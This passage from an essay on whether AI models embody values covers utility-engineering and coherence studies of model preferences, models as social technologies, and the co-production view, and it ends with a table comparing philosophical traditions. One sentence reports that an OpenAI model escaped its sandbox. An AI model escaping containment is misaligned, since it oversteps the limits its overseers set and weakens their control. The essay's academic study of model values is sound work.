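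He also wants people to be able to intervene in a system and adapt it to their own values, even if this allows some misuse. He accepts exceptions, such as the switch on a chainsaw that forces people to use both hands. For AI models, the question is which abilities are dangerous enough to justify a similar restriction.

### Does the model itself value anything?

A defender of neutrality could accept all these experiments and still agree with Pitt that only people can have values. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, reply that his argument works for bridges because bridges make no decisions. An artificial agent chooses between options, so it needs to rank outcomes, and it acts to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

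Under these theories, an agent embodies honesty only if it has an internal model of morality that it uses to rank its options. A cash machine doesn't qualify. It gives correct balances because its makers programmed it to, but nothing in it represents honesty.

They cite as evidence tests by Pan and colleagues on 134 text-based adventure games, in which the player's choices are labelled for wrongs such as lying, killing and stealing. One agent learned by trial and error to collect achievements. Another also had an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on everyday moral judgements that scored how immoral each option was and lowered the option's expected reward accordingly. The second agent behaved better in 10 of 13 categories and worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. When instructed to act morally, GPT-4 behaved better in every category except deception.

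The games show that designers can change an agent's conduct, but Pitt could say that the values belong to the people who wrote the instructions or supplied the moral judgements. Traits that nobody endorsed, such as the preference for "Freedom" in Llama-based reward models, are a better challenge to his view. Pitt would have to deny that this preference is a value and call it a regularity in the scores. A thermostat also acts to bring about a set temperature, but few people would say that it values warmth, so it matters whether a model's choices are consistent with one another.

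Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that they do. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose. They then fitted a model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

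where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the formula fits well, one scale of utility can represent the choices. They also looked for cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models the figure was below 1%, and they conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar argue in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) that a utility function fitted to a fixed list proves little. A model that prefers a drug that eases a disease over a new park should also prefer a drug that cures the disease over the park. They built 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each more desirable than the one before, and had models choose between every statement and 30 others, 20 times each. A model passes for a given ladder and comparison statement if it chooses each statement on the ladder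 at least as often as the one before. The table shows the pass rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, and the largest model was not the most coherent. The test is strict in that one small dip counts as a failure, but lenient in that a model that always rejected the ladder statement would pass. Other AI models wrote the ladders and helped check them, so the test partly measures agreement with those models.

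Khan and colleagues' test with a neutral option had already cast doubt on one of Mazeika and colleagues' findings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that Mazeika and colleagues treat leftover inconsistencies as random variation, although surveys of models had shown how much the format matters. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) takes a middle position. It reports that advanced models have a core of values, but describes the expression of those values as a distribution that shifts under repeated questioning.

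The models' choices are far from random, which seems enough to show a lasting tendency that affects people. They don't yet seem coherent enough to show that a model endorses anything in Pitt's sense, and even perfectly coherent choices might not persuade him.

### Models as social technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They think it is a mistake to see the models as agents at all. A language model condenses a vast body of text, much as a market price condenses a lot of information about production into one number. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, as well as the people who rated the model's answers.

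The comparison helps to explain how a system can favour some interests without intending anything, because any summary leaves things out. Market prices, for example, may not reflect the harm done by carbon emissions unless a government adds a tax. A reward model similarly leaves out what raters cannot see in an answer, such as whether a pupil learns from it. Farrell and colleagues also expect models to do worst in situations that are rare in their training data, which gives people with unusual needs a reason to object.

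Their claim that large models are not agents has held up poorly. They wrote that the models "simply sample and generate text and images" and that scaling would not turn them into agents. Models now carry out long tasks on computers, and one of OpenAI's has escaped its sandbox. But their view that a model is a summary of other people's writing still stands, because an agent can also be such a summary.

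The co-production view is more radical. The science and technology scholar Sheila Jasanoff uses "co-production" for the way technology and society shape each other. Some who take this view deny that anyone can put values into a program, because values are what people consider important, and their meanings change, whereas a program is a string of symbols. They argue that people attribute values to a system because of its effects, and that different groups may attribute conflicting ones.

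Lambrecht and Tucker studied an advert for jobs in science and technology that they had worded to be neutral between the sexes. Fewer women than men saw it on a social network, because advertisers pay more to reach young women and the program that placed the adverts kept costs down. The outcome depended on the auction and other companies' bids as well as the code, so an engineer could not find the cause by looking for a sexist line of code.

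When Christian and colleagues changed only the base model, the reward model's scores changed too, so part of the cause lies in the base model, whatever we call the difference. The co-production view is still right that training does not insert a value as a separate part. People also had to decide that "success" belongs under agency before anyone could call Llama's scores a value bias.

### What each tradition keeps

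The intention account of embodiment needs the most revision for learned systems, because it treats the designers' aims as part of what the artifact is. Theories about effects need less revision, but applying them requires finding those effects by repeated testing instead of inspection.

| Tradition | What carries over | What needs to change | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality thesis (Pitt) | The demand for evidence | "Value" needs a definition that doesn't exclude machines in advance | The claim that only makers' and users' values affect the outcome |
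| Winner's politics of artifacts | A design can settle a dispute without anyone planning it | "Design" includes the base model and the training data | Reading a system's politics from its visible structure |
| Intention account (Van de Poel and Kroes) | Makers must redesign once they know of a harm | Designers must check for lost values after every update | Treating a trait as no part of the artifact's values because nobody intended it |
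| Affordance account (Klenk, Tollon) | Value depends on users and circumstances, and comes in degrees | It must cover what the system does as well as what it enables | Working out what a system enables by examining its parts |
| Value sensitive design | Designers should work out what a value means before they build | Requirements become training signals and tests | Assuming that a requirement in the training is a feature of the product |
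| Feenberg's critical theory | Technical standards can hide social choices | The technical code includes reward weights and release tests | Expecting a redesign to last without further testing |
| Scripts and mediation | Things shape what people do and judge | A script is a tendency across many replies | Reading the script from one reply |
| Critique of solutionism | Better training cannot show whose view should prevail | Critics must separate value conflicts from failures of control | Assuming that developers get the behaviour they train for |
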